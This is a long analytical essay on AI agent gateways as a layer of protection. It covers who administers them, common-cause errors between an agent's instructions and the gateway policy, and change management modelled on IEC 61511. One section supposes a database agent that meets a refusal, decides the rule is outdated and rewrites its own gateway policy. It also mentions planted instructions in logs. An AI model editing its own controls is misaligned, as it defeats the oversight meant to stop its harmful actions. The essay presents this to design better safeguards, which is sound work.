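Agentgateway, which runs on Kubernetes, divides control by namespace, a named partition to which a company assigns rights. A policy must be in the same namespace as whatever it governs, so a platform team can keep gateway-wide rules in its own namespace while application teams write rules for their own services. The platform team can also own the main traffic routes and delegate the management of parts of them to application teams.

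By default, the more specific setting takes precedence, so for most fields an application team's rule for its route replaces the platform team's rule for the whole gateway. The platform team can prevent this for its traffic settings with the "Override" option. The option does not cover the settings that agentgateway calls "backend", where a value in a target system's own definition takes precedence over an attached policy. A security team that relies on backend settings therefore also has to control the definitions of the target systems.

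agentgateway's *Authorization* describes three kinds of authorisation rule, "Deny", "Require" and "Allow", which the software checks in that order. A request that fails a Require rule is rejected, even if an Allow rule would admit it. For the database agent, the security team could write a gateway-wide Require rule that limits calls to non-production schemas. This comes close to the data owner's maximum in the design by Millstone and colleagues. A company that lets application teams attach authorisation rules to their own routes should still test what the combined rules allow.

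The *Policy RBAC Role Matrix* of AI Agent Assembly, a little-known project, lets a developer create, change and delete policies for individual agents and tools, but requires an organisation administrator for policies that cover the whole organisation. This arrangement is harmless if agent-level rules can only tighten organisation-level ones. If they can also relax them, the developer controls the policy that matters most for their own agent.

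Okta's main business is managing employees' logins. Anthony (2026), in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*, reports that Okta's recently launched gateway puts the company in the path of agents' actions, where it had mostly not been before. Okta recommends delegating tasks to narrower roles instead of relying on super administrators, who can do everything, and provides a standard role for AI agent administrators.

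Holders of that role can create and change agents, and can also change the catalogue of MCP servers through which agents reach their tools. According to Okta's *AI agent administrators*, they can't configure the servers that issue authorisations, manage user groups or certify agents' access. This division is better than a single all-powerful role, but an agent team with the standard role could still alter the catalogue, on which enforcement partly depends. Okta's guidance is also inconsistent about MCP servers, since a separate table allows only super administrators or holders of a custom role to add them. Neither list of rights mentions the gateway by name, so a customer would have to ask Okta which role can edit the gateway's rules, or test it.

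Coding agents are the reverse of the AWS case. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* covers central settings for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on developers' machines. A company can use them to forbid particular commands and file reads, and to make the agent ignore permission rules that developers write for themselves. Only people with an Owner role in the company's account can view or edit the settings, so by default developers do not control the policy. The audit log records the account and device behind each change, with references to the old and new values.

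Claude Code itself enforces its central settings. Anthropic calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and recommends settings files protected by the operating system for companies that manage their employees' devices. To count a gateway as an independent layer, a company needs both separate administration and a separate enforcement point. Claude Code's central settings lack the separate enforcement point, and AWS's full-access option lacks separate administration.

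Device-level settings increase the number of people who can change the gateway. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that Claude Code normally takes nearly all its policy from the highest-ranked source available, and central settings rank above those on the device. A company that uses both must therefore identify both the account Owners and the device administrators. Several teams can also own separate files of the device policy, which Claude Code merges in alphabetical order. It combines their lists of forbidden actions, but for a setting with a single value it uses the value in the last file, so a team's influence depends partly on its file's name.

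### Agents with write access to their own controls

An agent is an identity like any other, and sometimes it appears on both lists. Suppose the company also has its database agent maintain the infrastructure code that defines the company's servers, networks and permissions. If the gateway's settings are in the same repository, the agent can edit its own gateway. AWS advises customers to keep policies in version control "alongside infrastructure code". This gives them a record of every edit, but it also lets an agent with this second job edit the policies.

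An agent can also gain the ability to change its gateway through inherited credentials, which takes less planning. An engineer who starts a coding agent in a terminal often lets it use whatever logins the engineer has. If those logins can administer the gateway, so can the agent, even though it isn't on any list of gateway administrators. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a related habit, in which a developer pastes a personal access token into an agent's configuration. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the developer took an action, so nobody can count how often the agent used the access.

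Agents can sometimes change the gateway themselves, through a tool. According to PolicyLayer's *policy_create*, the MCP server that AWS provides for AgentCore offers agents a tool for creating gateway policies. PolicyLayer rates the tool a medium risk, but it has an interest in the matter because it promotes a proxy for restricting such tools. The tool should have no more authority than the AWS role behind it, and a company can withhold policy rights from that role. The reviewer still needs to know that the tool exists, because it would not appear in a list of human administrators.

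Letting an agent change the gateway undermines the risk calculation more than letting an engineer change it. An engineer's mistake at the gateway and the agent's forbidden call will usually happen at different times and for different reasons. An agent that can change the gateway can produce both in one task. It receives a refusal as an error, and a capable agent tends to treat errors as problems to solve. If it concludes that the rule is out of date and that it has the right to update it, it may do so in good faith, much as a helpful employee would. The forbidden call has then caused the gateway to fail, so the two events are no longer independent.

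Suppose the database agent changes the policy to permit the deletion before one in ten of its forbidden attempts. At two attempts a year, those cases alone produce 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 deletions a year, ten times the original forecast. The risk reduction factor then cannot exceed 10, however reliable the gateway's software is.

The remedy is to give the agent its own identity, so that a company can see and limit the agent's rights. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes an identity for each agent and a boundary that restricts the agent to resources an administrator names. The administrator could leave the gateway's configuration out of those resources. An agent that maintains infrastructure code may still usefully draft changes to the gateway, if the policy is in a separate repository and a person has to approve each change. The reviewer should also draw an arrow from one agent to another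 if the first can instruct the second, since an agent without write access may be able to ask an agent with write access to make a change.

### One vendor for the agent and the gateway

With a hosted gateway, people outside the company that uses the agent also have access. The vendor's staff maintain the software, the identity service and the log store, and the same vendor may also run the agent. For example, Google's gateway governs agents on two of Google's own platforms, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. AWS is in a similar position with AgentCore, as is Anthropic with Claude Code.

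On the customer's side, Google's defaults are good. It intends security administrators to manage the policy, and the gateway blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. However, in its training exercise, *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, one person with Owner access to a project and organisation-wide permissions sets up the tools, the agent and the gateway. This is reasonable for an exercise, but a team that built its production system this way would start with no separate administration.

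The customer cannot carry out steps 2 and 3 on the vendor's side because it cannot see the vendor's accounts. It can ask the vendor whether the same staff release the agent platform and the gateway, whether customers can postpone an update to one while accepting an update to the other, and whether an outside auditor has examined access to both. It has to take the answers largely on trust.

How much this matters depends on the initiating event. If the customer's own instructions cause the agent to attempt deletions, the vendor played no part, and a gateway administered by the customer's security team may well be independent of the cause. If a new model version causes the attempts, the vendor produced both the cause and the gateway. The customer would then want evidence that one release, or one mistaken assumption behind it, cannot change the agent's behaviour and weaken the gateway at the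 same time. Claude Code's central settings are weakest here because the agent and the enforcement are in the same program, so one update replaces both.

Customers have some ways to bring in a second party. Google's gateway can let another supplier's authorisation engine decide on a request. The rules are then outside Google's control, although Google's software still has to consult the engine and act on its answer. Anthropic lets companies deliver Claude Code's settings from their own server, which moves the policy there, although the client still enforces it.

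A gateway from a different supplier than the agent's provides more separation. Okta's gateway works with Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and other agents that Okta does not make. However, Okta has the customer's teams point their agents at the gateway's address, so the route is initially set in the agent configuration. To make the gateway the only route, the customer needs a network rule controlled by someone outside those teams. A second supplier also does not help if the agent team administers both products.

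For the database agent, the database's own permissions may already provide a safeguard separate from all these arrangements. If the finance department's administrator denies the gateway's database login the right to delete production data, a mistake in the gateway policy cannot cause a deletion, no matter who made it. The vendor cannot restore that right through the gateway either, unless it also hosts the database.

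## What happens when one team writes both the agent configuration and the policy

Tracing logins shows who can change a gateway, but not whose assumptions its policy is based on. In the "archive" example, the agent team's mistake entered the policy through a request to another team. If the agent team writes the policy itself, it puts the mistake there directly.

### One false belief in two texts

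Suppose the invented company has a database called "customers_copy", which an engineer created two years ago to test a new index. The sales department now uses it to record which customers have asked not to be contacted, because changing the main database would have taken months. Nobody told the agent team, which still thinks it is a test copy.

The team believes that "customers_copy" is a test database, so its agent configuration gives the agent the right to delete that database and instructs the agent to remove test databases when disk space runs low. The gateway policy refuses the deletion of any database on a protected list, and the team leaves "customers_copy" off that list for the same reason.

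One night the disk fills up, and the agent calls the delete tool for "customers_copy". The gateway doesn't find that name on the protected list, so it forwards the call. It has applied the policy as written, but the policy didn't protect the database. The log shows a permitted deletion of a test database, much like the dozens before it.

A missing entry does far more damage when the agent's instructions contain the same mistake. Say the company has a hundred production databases, and ninety-nine are on the gateway's list. If the agent's forbidden attempts were spread randomly across all hundred, the gateway would let through about one in a hundred, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. But the mistaken belief that led the team to leave "customers_copy" off the list also led it to tell the agent to delete that database, so the gateway fails on every attempt that results from the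 belief.

Ordinary checks are poor at catching this. The two texts match, so comparing them reveals nothing. A test that tries to delete each database on the protected list will also pass, because "customers_copy" isn't on that list.

The company could reverse the policy, so that the gateway permits deletions only from a list of test copies. This would protect databases that the team has never heard of. It wouldn't protect "customers_copy", because the team wrongly believes that it is a test copy and would add it to the list.

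### The common-cause fraction

The effect on the risk calculation depends on how many demands come from shared errors. Let the common-cause fraction, c, be the share of demands produced by an error that the gateway policy also contains. The gateway fails on all of these. On the remaining demands, a share of 1 − c, it fails with its ordinary probability, p. Adding the two gives

probability of failure given a demand = c × 1 + (1 − c) × p = c + (1 − c)p

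and the risk reduction factor is one divided by this. The table applies the formula to the database example, with two forbidden attempts a year and p = 0.01.

| Common-cause fraction (c) | Probability of failure given a demand | Risk reduction factor | Production deletions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.0595 | 17 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.109 | 9 | 0.22 |

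A shared error in one demand in a hundred is enough to halve the factor. To keep a factor of 90, the company would need c to be about 0.001, or one demand in nine hundred. A factor of 10, roughly the limit that IEC 61511 sets for a layer not built to the standard's requirements, is much easier to support because it holds even if a shared error occurs in about one demand in eleven.

The factor can never exceed 1/c, because the second term, (1 − c)p, cannot be negative and the probability of failure is therefore always at least c. With c = 0.05, even a gateway that never failed for any other reason would reach only 20. Cutting p tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, would raise the factor only from 17 to just under 20. Halving c to 0.025, with p still at 0.01, would raise it to 29.

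The fraction counts demands, not errors. If a team holds twenty false beliefs and one of them is in the instructions for a nightly clean-up job, that belief could cause most of the forbidden attempts. Many attempts have causes unrelated to the team's beliefs, such as the model misreading a database name or an attacker planting an instruction in a log that the agent reads.

An analyst can therefore estimate c in two steps, as

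c = s × r

where s is the share of demands that come from mistakes in the agent configuration, and r is the share of those demands whose mistake is also in the gateway policy. If mistakes in the configuration cause a fifth of the attempts, and half of these involve a mistake that the policy repeats, c is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the factor is 9. If a second author brought r down to 0.1, c would fall to 0.02 and the factor would rise to about 34.

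A low c can be misleading, however. Suppose c is 0.1 at two attempts a year, and attackers then add eighteen unrelated attempts. Shared errors still cause 0.2 attempts a year, but c falls to 0.01 and the factor improves from 9 to 50. Production deletions still rise from 0.22 to 0.40 a year, so the company should look at expected losses as well as the factor.

The formula assumes that a shared error always defeats the gateway, but a general rule, such as a limit on how much data a single call may delete, might stop some of these attempts. The analyst can leave those attempts out of c as long as the rule doesn't depend on the same belief.

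### Dependence in human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with people. When an operator gets one step wrong, the engineers need to estimate how likely that operator or a colleague is to get the next one wrong too. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does this with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst uses judgement to pick one of five levels of dependence between tasks.

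Each level of dependence has a formula for the chance of failing the second task after failing the first. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives these formulas as (1 + 19k)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6k)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + k)/2 for high dependence, where k is the chance of failing the second task if the two tasks are independent. They have the same form as the gateway formula. For example, the low dependence formula can be written as 1/20 + (19/20)k, so c is 1/20 and k takes the place of p.

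| THERP level | Meaning in the handbook | c | Risk reduction factor | Production deletions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The first task has no effect on the second | 0 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Low | Clearly more than zero, but not much more | 1/20 | 17 | 0.12 |
| Moderate | Between low and high | 1/7 | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| High | The first task very substantially affects the second | 1/2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Complete | Failure on the first task makes failure on the second inevitable | 1 | 1 | 2 |

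In the gateway case, the two tasks are writing the agent configuration and writing the gateway policy. The table assumes that a configuration mistake causes every forbidden attempt. If some attempts have other causes, the THERP value corresponds to r, and the analyst has to multiply it by s to get c.

According to Swain and Guttmann, complete dependence is unusual between two people, but zero dependence is rarer still. Complete dependence is more common between two actions by the same person. Dependence between people increases with similarities in status, training and responsibilities. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts who are unsure between two levels of dependence to choose the higher one.

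Their tax return example shows why the type of error matters. If someone checks a column of figures by adding it up again in the same way, the second attempt has a high dependence on the first. Adding in the opposite direction makes the dependence low. By the next day, the person will have forgotten the sums, so a fresh calculation is practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably interpret it the same way on both days, and the dependence is high or complete.

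An agent team that waits a week before writing the gateway policy will probably not repeat a typing error, but it will still mistake "customers_copy" for a test copy.

The tax return example also shows the limits of using a second person. If a client gives an accountant a wrong but believable record of expenses, the accountant can't detect the error, and Swain and Guttmann treat this as complete dependence. A platform team that enters the agent team's list of protected databases likewise can't detect a believable error in that list.

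People sometimes notice a shared cause of error in time to limit the damage. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician sets up test equipment incorrectly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. The first appears to need adjustment, so the technician adjusts it. Swain and Guttmann judge that, nine times out of ten, the technician will become suspicious when the second also appears to need adjustment, and will recheck the test equipment. Someone who writes a gateway policy after writing the agent's instructions gets no such warning, because the policy's list of protected databases matches those instructions.

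SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, replaces much of this judgement with four questions: whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew receives additional cues before the second task. Dependence is complete if the same crew does both tasks in the same place within a short time, and low if a different crew does the second task much later.

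Taken literally, these rules would give a gateway no credit if one team wrote both its policy and the agent's instructions in the same office on the same afternoon. That is probably too harsh, because SPAR-H is about operators at control panels, and a policy author has time to think. Even so, a change of crew lowers the dependence but does not necessarily eliminate it, and a c of 1/20 still limits the factor to less than 20.

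The most useful question for gateways may be whether the second author has a cue that the agent team lacked. The second author would get one by asking the sales department what it keeps in each database, but not by reading the agent team's notes.

NRC researchers have since developed another model, which covers how a first failure changes the context of later actions instead of only counting what the two actions have in common. The database example fits this model well. Once the agent team has written in its instructions that "customers_copy" is disposable, the next engineer who wonders about the database has a document that appears to answer the question.

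### How well founded the numbers are

The THERP values look more precise than they are. According to Yang and Park, the handbook assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the values from experimental records of student operators raising the power of a simulated nuclear reactor from 2% to 50%. They looked for pairs of actions where the same student failed both. For the eight pairs they list as examples, the estimated dependence ranges from 20% to 100%. They call the analysis preliminary, and the figures are very uncertain because each rests on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials and because they had to take the independent failure probability from SPAR-H.

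Nobody appears to have measured c for gateway policies, so the worked figures are illustrations and not forecasts. Yang and Park's formula could in principle supply an estimate. In the notation used here, it is

c = (m − wp) / (w(1 − p))

where w is the number of demands and m is the number that the gateway let through. A company would need a reliable value for p and a way of finding the forbidden calls that its gateway had allowed, which is hard if nobody knows that they were forbidden.

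The company would also need many more demands. At two attempts a year, the database agent would make only twenty in ten years. If the gateway stopped all twenty, its probability of failure could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ten years without a loss would therefore support a factor of only about 7.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Separate authors should help if the problem is one team's beliefs. The best-known test of this idea comes from N-version programming, in which several people write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

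*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, answered questions by email so that nobody received informal hints, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set of tests for each program so that a single set would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

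They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9% of the time.

But the programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance. At least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

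Their data for pairs of programs from different universities can serve as a rough guide to c if one program is treated as the agent and the other as the gateway. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those, although it failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall. With program 8 as the agent, c is 1. With the roles reversed, c is about 0.35, because program 20 also failed on 613 inputs that program 8 handled correctly.

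These are extreme cases. Programs 3 and 22 both failed much more often, but with program 3 as the agent, c is only about 0.01. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together, partly because some of the programs never failed at all. Knowing that two authors worked separately is therefore little help in estimating c for their programs.

The specification doesn't seem to have been at fault. Knight and Leveson had revised it after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities, and they attribute the shared faults they describe to gaps in the students' knowledge. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180 degrees.

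Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Similarly, two engineers who had never met could both assume that a database with "copy" in its name holds no original data.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the student programmers had followed a casual development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own six-program experiment, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

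Knight and Leveson reply that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. They point out that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates, so it is hard to blame the result on careless work.

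Knight and Leveson were defending their own research, so a separate experiment carries more weight. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by David Eckhardt at NASA tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that the programs did not fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the programmers had used a method closely related to UCLA's, and the group included one of the critics, John Kelly.

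The objection about size is reasonable for aircraft software, which is far longer than the few hundred lines the students wrote. It matters less for gateways, because their policies are usually short too. A more important difference is that the students all wrote the same program, while an agent's instructions and a gateway policy have different purposes. Someone asked to list what must never happen may notice dangers that someone asked to get work done would miss. How much this lowers c is unknown.

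Separate authorship still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 0.004%. Many companies would welcome that improvement by a factor of about 17, but it is far below the factor of several hundred that independence would have given.

More testing may not reveal what the team left out of the policy. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as the programmers. An agent team that writes the gateway's tests as well as its policy is likely to leave "customers_copy" out of both.

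Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when software has to be extremely reliable, and that the subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to make it an axiom. A claimed factor of 100 for one gateway is far below that level of reliability, but a company that multiplied the factors of three such gateways to claim a million would be much closer to it.

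In an older experiment, Kelly and Avizienis gave their programmers three specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person. Knight and Leveson remark that the specifications' independence was "syntactic only". The same is true when an agent team writes its instructions in English and its gateway policy in a formal policy language, because both files reflect the same beliefs.

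### Two teams and one coding assistant

Separate authors may now make the same mistake for a new reason: both asked the same coding assistant to write the first draft. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that cost was always a major obstacle to N-version programming, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions now that language models have made programs cheaper to write. Additional versions improve reliability only if their mistakes differ.

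Suppose the platform team at the invented company writes the gateway policy without consulting the agent team, but both teams use the same assistant, which has access to the company's repositories. A two-year-old file there describes "customers_copy" as a scratch database for testing an index. When the agent team asks for a clean-up job, the assistant reads the file and drafts the right to delete the database. When the platform team asks for a list of databases to protect, the assistant reads the same file and leaves "customers_copy" off the list. Each draft looks sensible to the team reviewing it, so neither team has a reason to contact the sales department.

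The model and the file are both shared here. Switching to an assistant built on a different model might help the platform team avoid a misreading peculiar to the first model, but it would not help if the new model correctly read the same out-of-date file. Different models may also learn from much the same public text, including the same conventions for naming databases, so models from different vendors may still make the same errors.

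Researchers could test this with Knight and Leveson's design. They would give several models the same description of a company's databases, have each draft a gateway policy, and run all the policies on the same forbidden calls. They would compare the number of calls that two policies both allowed with the number expected if the policies failed independently. Repeating this with several drafts from one model would show how much a second model helps. To estimate c, the researchers would also need agent configurations drafted by the models, and a count of the forbidden calls that each configuration produced and each policy allowed.

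Until such results exist for gateway policies, Swain and Guttmann's advice to choose the higher level when in doubt seems sensible. Two drafts from the same assistant, based on the same files, should count as one author's work unless the reviewers have checked the facts against another source. Using the assistant does not reduce independence if the platform team first asks each department which databases it relies on and then has the assistant turn the answers into rules.

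### The errors that a second author removes

Separate authorship works best against accidental errors. If an engineer mistypes a database name and pastes the same list into the agent configuration and the policy, both files contain the error. A second author who compiles a separate list may also make mistakes, but rarely the same ones.

Having a second author write the policy removes many local assumptions, such as a team's private understanding that "copy" means disposable. The second author has to come from outside the group that shares the assumption. A colleague who moved from the agent team last month may still hold it.

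Convenience is another shared cause. Every refusal interrupts the agent team's work, so the team has a motive both to give its agent broad rights and to write a permissive policy. A platform team doesn't feel those interruptions directly, so it is less tempted to allow deletions from every database whose name begins with "customers", though the agent team can still press for the change.

Having separate teams write the agent configuration and the policy does little to prevent errors that come from material both teams use, such as a specification, an inventory or a coding assistant's draft, because even careful teams will copy the same error.

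Suppose c is 0.10 when the agent team writes everything, and that 0.04 of this comes from errors in the company's inventory and the rest from the team's own slips, assumptions and convenience. If a second team takes over the policy and avoids all of the agent team's own errors, c falls to 0.04. The risk reduction factor rises from 9 to 20, and expected losses fall from 0.22 to 0.10 production databases a year. That may well justify the time a second team needs to learn about the databases. But however well the second team writes the policy, the factor cannot exceed 25 until someone checks the inventory against what the databases contain.

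## How changes to the agent and the policy should be controlled

A second author can improve a gateway policy when it is first written. After that, the agent team adds tools, rewrites instructions and adopts new models, and people ask for exceptions to rules that get in their way. Any of these changes can undo the protection the company calculated at the start.

Chemical companies rely on management of change to prevent this. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), a guide for inspectors of hazardous sites in the European Union, attributes a large share of past chemical accidents to companies that failed to screen or analyse a change, and mentions the disasters at Flixborough and Texas City. Sometimes nobody recognised that the change was risky, and sometimes people assessed the risk poorly or carried out the change badly.

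### The steps of clause 17

Under clause 17 of IEC 61511, in the 2003 text reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, a company must have a procedure for authorising and controlling changes before it modifies a safety instrumented system. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports that changes to existing systems must also meet the 2016 edition. By analogy, a company that set up its gateway informally would still need a formal procedure for changing it.

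Many companies keep gateway policies in a code repository, where engineers propose edits as pull requests that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the official version. Suppose the invented company's gateway now permits deletions only from listed test databases. The agent team has created databases named "load_test_1" and "load_test_2", and an engineer proposes a rule that permits deletions from any database whose name begins with "load".

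| Step in clause 17 | Counterpart for the gateway policy |
|---|---|
| Request | The pull request contains the new rule and the reason the agent needs it |
| Hazards affected | The engineer names the losses that the rule could allow, such as the deletion of a production database |
| Impact analysis | The policy owner runs the old and new policies on past calls and on a full list of databases, and examines every decision that differs |
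| Authorisation | The policy owner approves the request, and the pipeline refuses to install an unapproved version |
| Test of the change | The agent can delete "load_test_1" |
| Test of what was not changed | The gateway still refuses to delete each production database |
| Record | The repository keeps the reason, analysis, approvals, test results and version history |
| Notification and training | The staff who supervise the agent learn what it may now delete |

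The company also has a production database called "loading_dock", which holds the warehouse schedule, and the new rule would let the agent delete it. The engineer's test would still pass, because the agent can delete "load_test_1" as intended. Checking the rule against past calls would also miss the mistake if the agent had never tried to delete "loading_dock". Checking it against the full list of databases would catch the mistake, and so would testing that permissions the change wasn't meant to affect are still the same.

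If the impact analysis finds an effect on safety, clause 17.2.3 requires the company to return to the earliest affected phase of the safety life cycle. For "loading_dock", correcting the rule is probably enough. If the change introduces a new way to lose data, the company has to repeat the hazard analysis and may need to revise the frequency of demands as well as the rule.

Clause 16.3.1.6 requires a full proof test after any change to the application logic, although it allows a partial test with an appropriate review. The exception is useful in a plant, where a full test has to include the valves and motors. A gateway's owner needs it less, because a computer can send a few thousand forbidden calls to a test copy of the gateway in minutes.

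The analysis should include the people who respond to the gateway. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* gives the example of a change to alarms and display colours that makes it harder for operators to respond, and so reduces the credit a company can claim. A gateway that refers doubtful calls to a person has the same weakness. If the company moves these referrals to a busy chat channel, the person may start approving them without reading them.

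According to slides from ABB (2015), the second edition has a related requirement that a functional safety assessment of a modification must consider the impact analysis. The assessor therefore has a reason to ask both whether somebody approved "load" as a safe prefix and how the policy owner knew it was safe.

Software can automate much of the record of changes. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform for governing agents that builds, tests and signs software after each code push, rejects anything unsigned, and records an event for every policy revision. These measures help to establish which version the company installed and where it came from, but they can't establish that the rule was right. The platform also uses a language model to translate written regulations into policy code. If the translation is wrong, a reviewer who reads only the English could approve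 a rule that the gateway never receives, so tests have to run on the translated code.

### Changes that alter the demands

According to a note to clause 17.1, companies should also review changes to the control system, other equipment, the process and operating conditions. They should check whether a change affects the nature or frequency of demands on the safety system and, if the effect is adverse, whether the risk reduction is still sufficient. The note is not binding, but clause 5.2.5.3 requires procedures for comparing the actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the risk assessment.

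*Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes how this went wrong at a small refinery. The designers of a process heater expected low fuel gas pressure to place a demand on its safety system about once in thirty years, so they specified SIL 1. Budget cuts later reduced gas filter maintenance from quarterly to yearly. The gas was dirty, the filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. Nobody had changed the safety system, and staff had kept up its proof tests, but a new calculation put the required level at SIL 3.

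The gap was discovered only because an auditor asked why the maintenance records listed so many replacement filters. Grone's text gives one demand a year, but the calculation uses 0.1. Grone also works for Schneider Electric's safety services business. The exact size of the jump is therefore doubtful, but more frequent demands do require more risk reduction.

A model upgrade can have the same effect on the database agent. Suppose the original forecast of 0.02 production deletions a year is also the most that the company will tolerate. The agent team then adopts a new model that completes more of its tasks but makes six forbidden attempts a year instead of two. With the gateway's PFD still at 0.01, the forecast becomes

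6 × 0.01 = 0.06 deletions a year

That is one deletion every 17 years instead of one every 50. The gateway's risk reduction factor is still 100, but the company now needs 300, which is in the SIL 2 range. Nobody has changed the gateway, and a proof test would find nothing wrong with it.

A change in the kind of attempt can do more damage than a change in the number of attempts. The old model always used the delete tool, which the gateway policy covers. The new one sometimes uses a general query tool, which the policy permits, to send a database command that empties the tables. If one of the six attempts is of this kind and is certain to succeed, the company can expect 1 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.05 losses a year, more than fifty times the original forecast. The risk reduction factor falls to about 6.

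The agent team should look for such effects before the upgrade. A month's trial in production would reveal little, because even at six attempts a year, a month has a 61% chance of passing without one. Running simulated tasks on a copy of the system filled with dummy data would reveal more. If the agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, the old model should make about 10 forbidden attempts in 50,000 simulated tasks, and the new one about 30.

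The policy owner could set a limit of 20. The old model would reach that limit by chance less than 1% of the time, and the new model would stay below it by chance about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the simulated tasks resemble real ones and that attempts occur independently. Running the same task five times is less informative than running five different tasks.

If the new model exceeds the limit, the company can keep the old model, withdraw some of the agent's credentials, strengthen the gateway or accept more risk. The agent team shouldn't decide alone to accept more risk, because the data belongs to other departments.

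Other changes outside the gateway need a similar check:

| Change | Possible effect on demands | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | More attempts, or attempts by other methods | Run the same simulated tasks with both versions |
| New instructions | The agent interprets a task more broadly | Run the tasks that the instructions govern |
| New tool | The agent has another way to destroy data | Ask the data owner what the tool must never touch |
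| Wider credentials | The database accepts calls that it used to reject | Recalculate without that safeguard |
| More work for the agent | Attempts rise with the number of tasks | Multiply the attempt rate by the increase |

### A new tool and its permission in one request

Suppose the agent team wants the agent to refresh test databases from backups. An engineer writes one pull request that adds a "restore" tool to the agent configuration and allows it in the gateway policy. The tool overwrites any existing database with the same name, but the team believes it always creates a new one. Restoring last week's backup of a production database would therefore erase a week of records.

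Changing the agent configuration and the gateway policy in one request is convenient because the tool works as soon as it is added, and the agent doesn't send a night's worth of calls that the gateway refuses. But the reviewer will tend to treat the request as a new feature and check whether it works. The mistaken belief about overwriting enters both the configuration and the policy, and if the reviewer misses it, the gateway can't stop the resulting calls.

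| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval by the agent team | Typing errors, broken tests, and misunderstandings that one colleague happens not to share | Beliefs that the whole team holds, and rules that are broad for the team's convenience |
| Approval by a separate policy owner | Rules that are wider than the task needs, and conflicts with what the data owner has asked for | False statements in the request that the policy owner has no reason to doubt |
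| Separate requests, with refusal as the default | The same errors, plus tools that arrive before anyone has considered their risks | Errors in a shared inventory, and tools that an existing broad rule already permits |

Joint approval is the fastest arrangement, and it is adequate for edits that only tighten the policy. It is a weak check on edits that relax the policy, because the approver comes from the group whose mistakes the gateway is supposed to stop.

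A separate policy owner is an improvement, but the form of the request discourages careful review. By the time it arrives, the agent team has built and tested the tool, and the proposed rule is already written. The policy owner can approve it in a minute or delay a finished project to investigate. A policy owner who knows databases well might ask what "restore" does to an existing one, but others will probably rely on the description.

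With separate requests, the agent team can release the tool, but the gateway refuses calls to it until the policy owner writes a rule. The policy owner starts from the data owner's requirements and the tool's documentation, and can inspect the refused calls to see which databases the agent tried to restore. A call that names a production database exposes the false belief before it causes a loss. However, the policy owner can also copy the agent team's suggested rule into the second request, and then the company gains little from separating the two.

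The gateway also has to actually refuse new tools by default. If an older rule permits every tool labelled "maintenance", the agent can use "restore" on the first night. Before giving the agent the new tool, the company should therefore test that the gateway refuses it.

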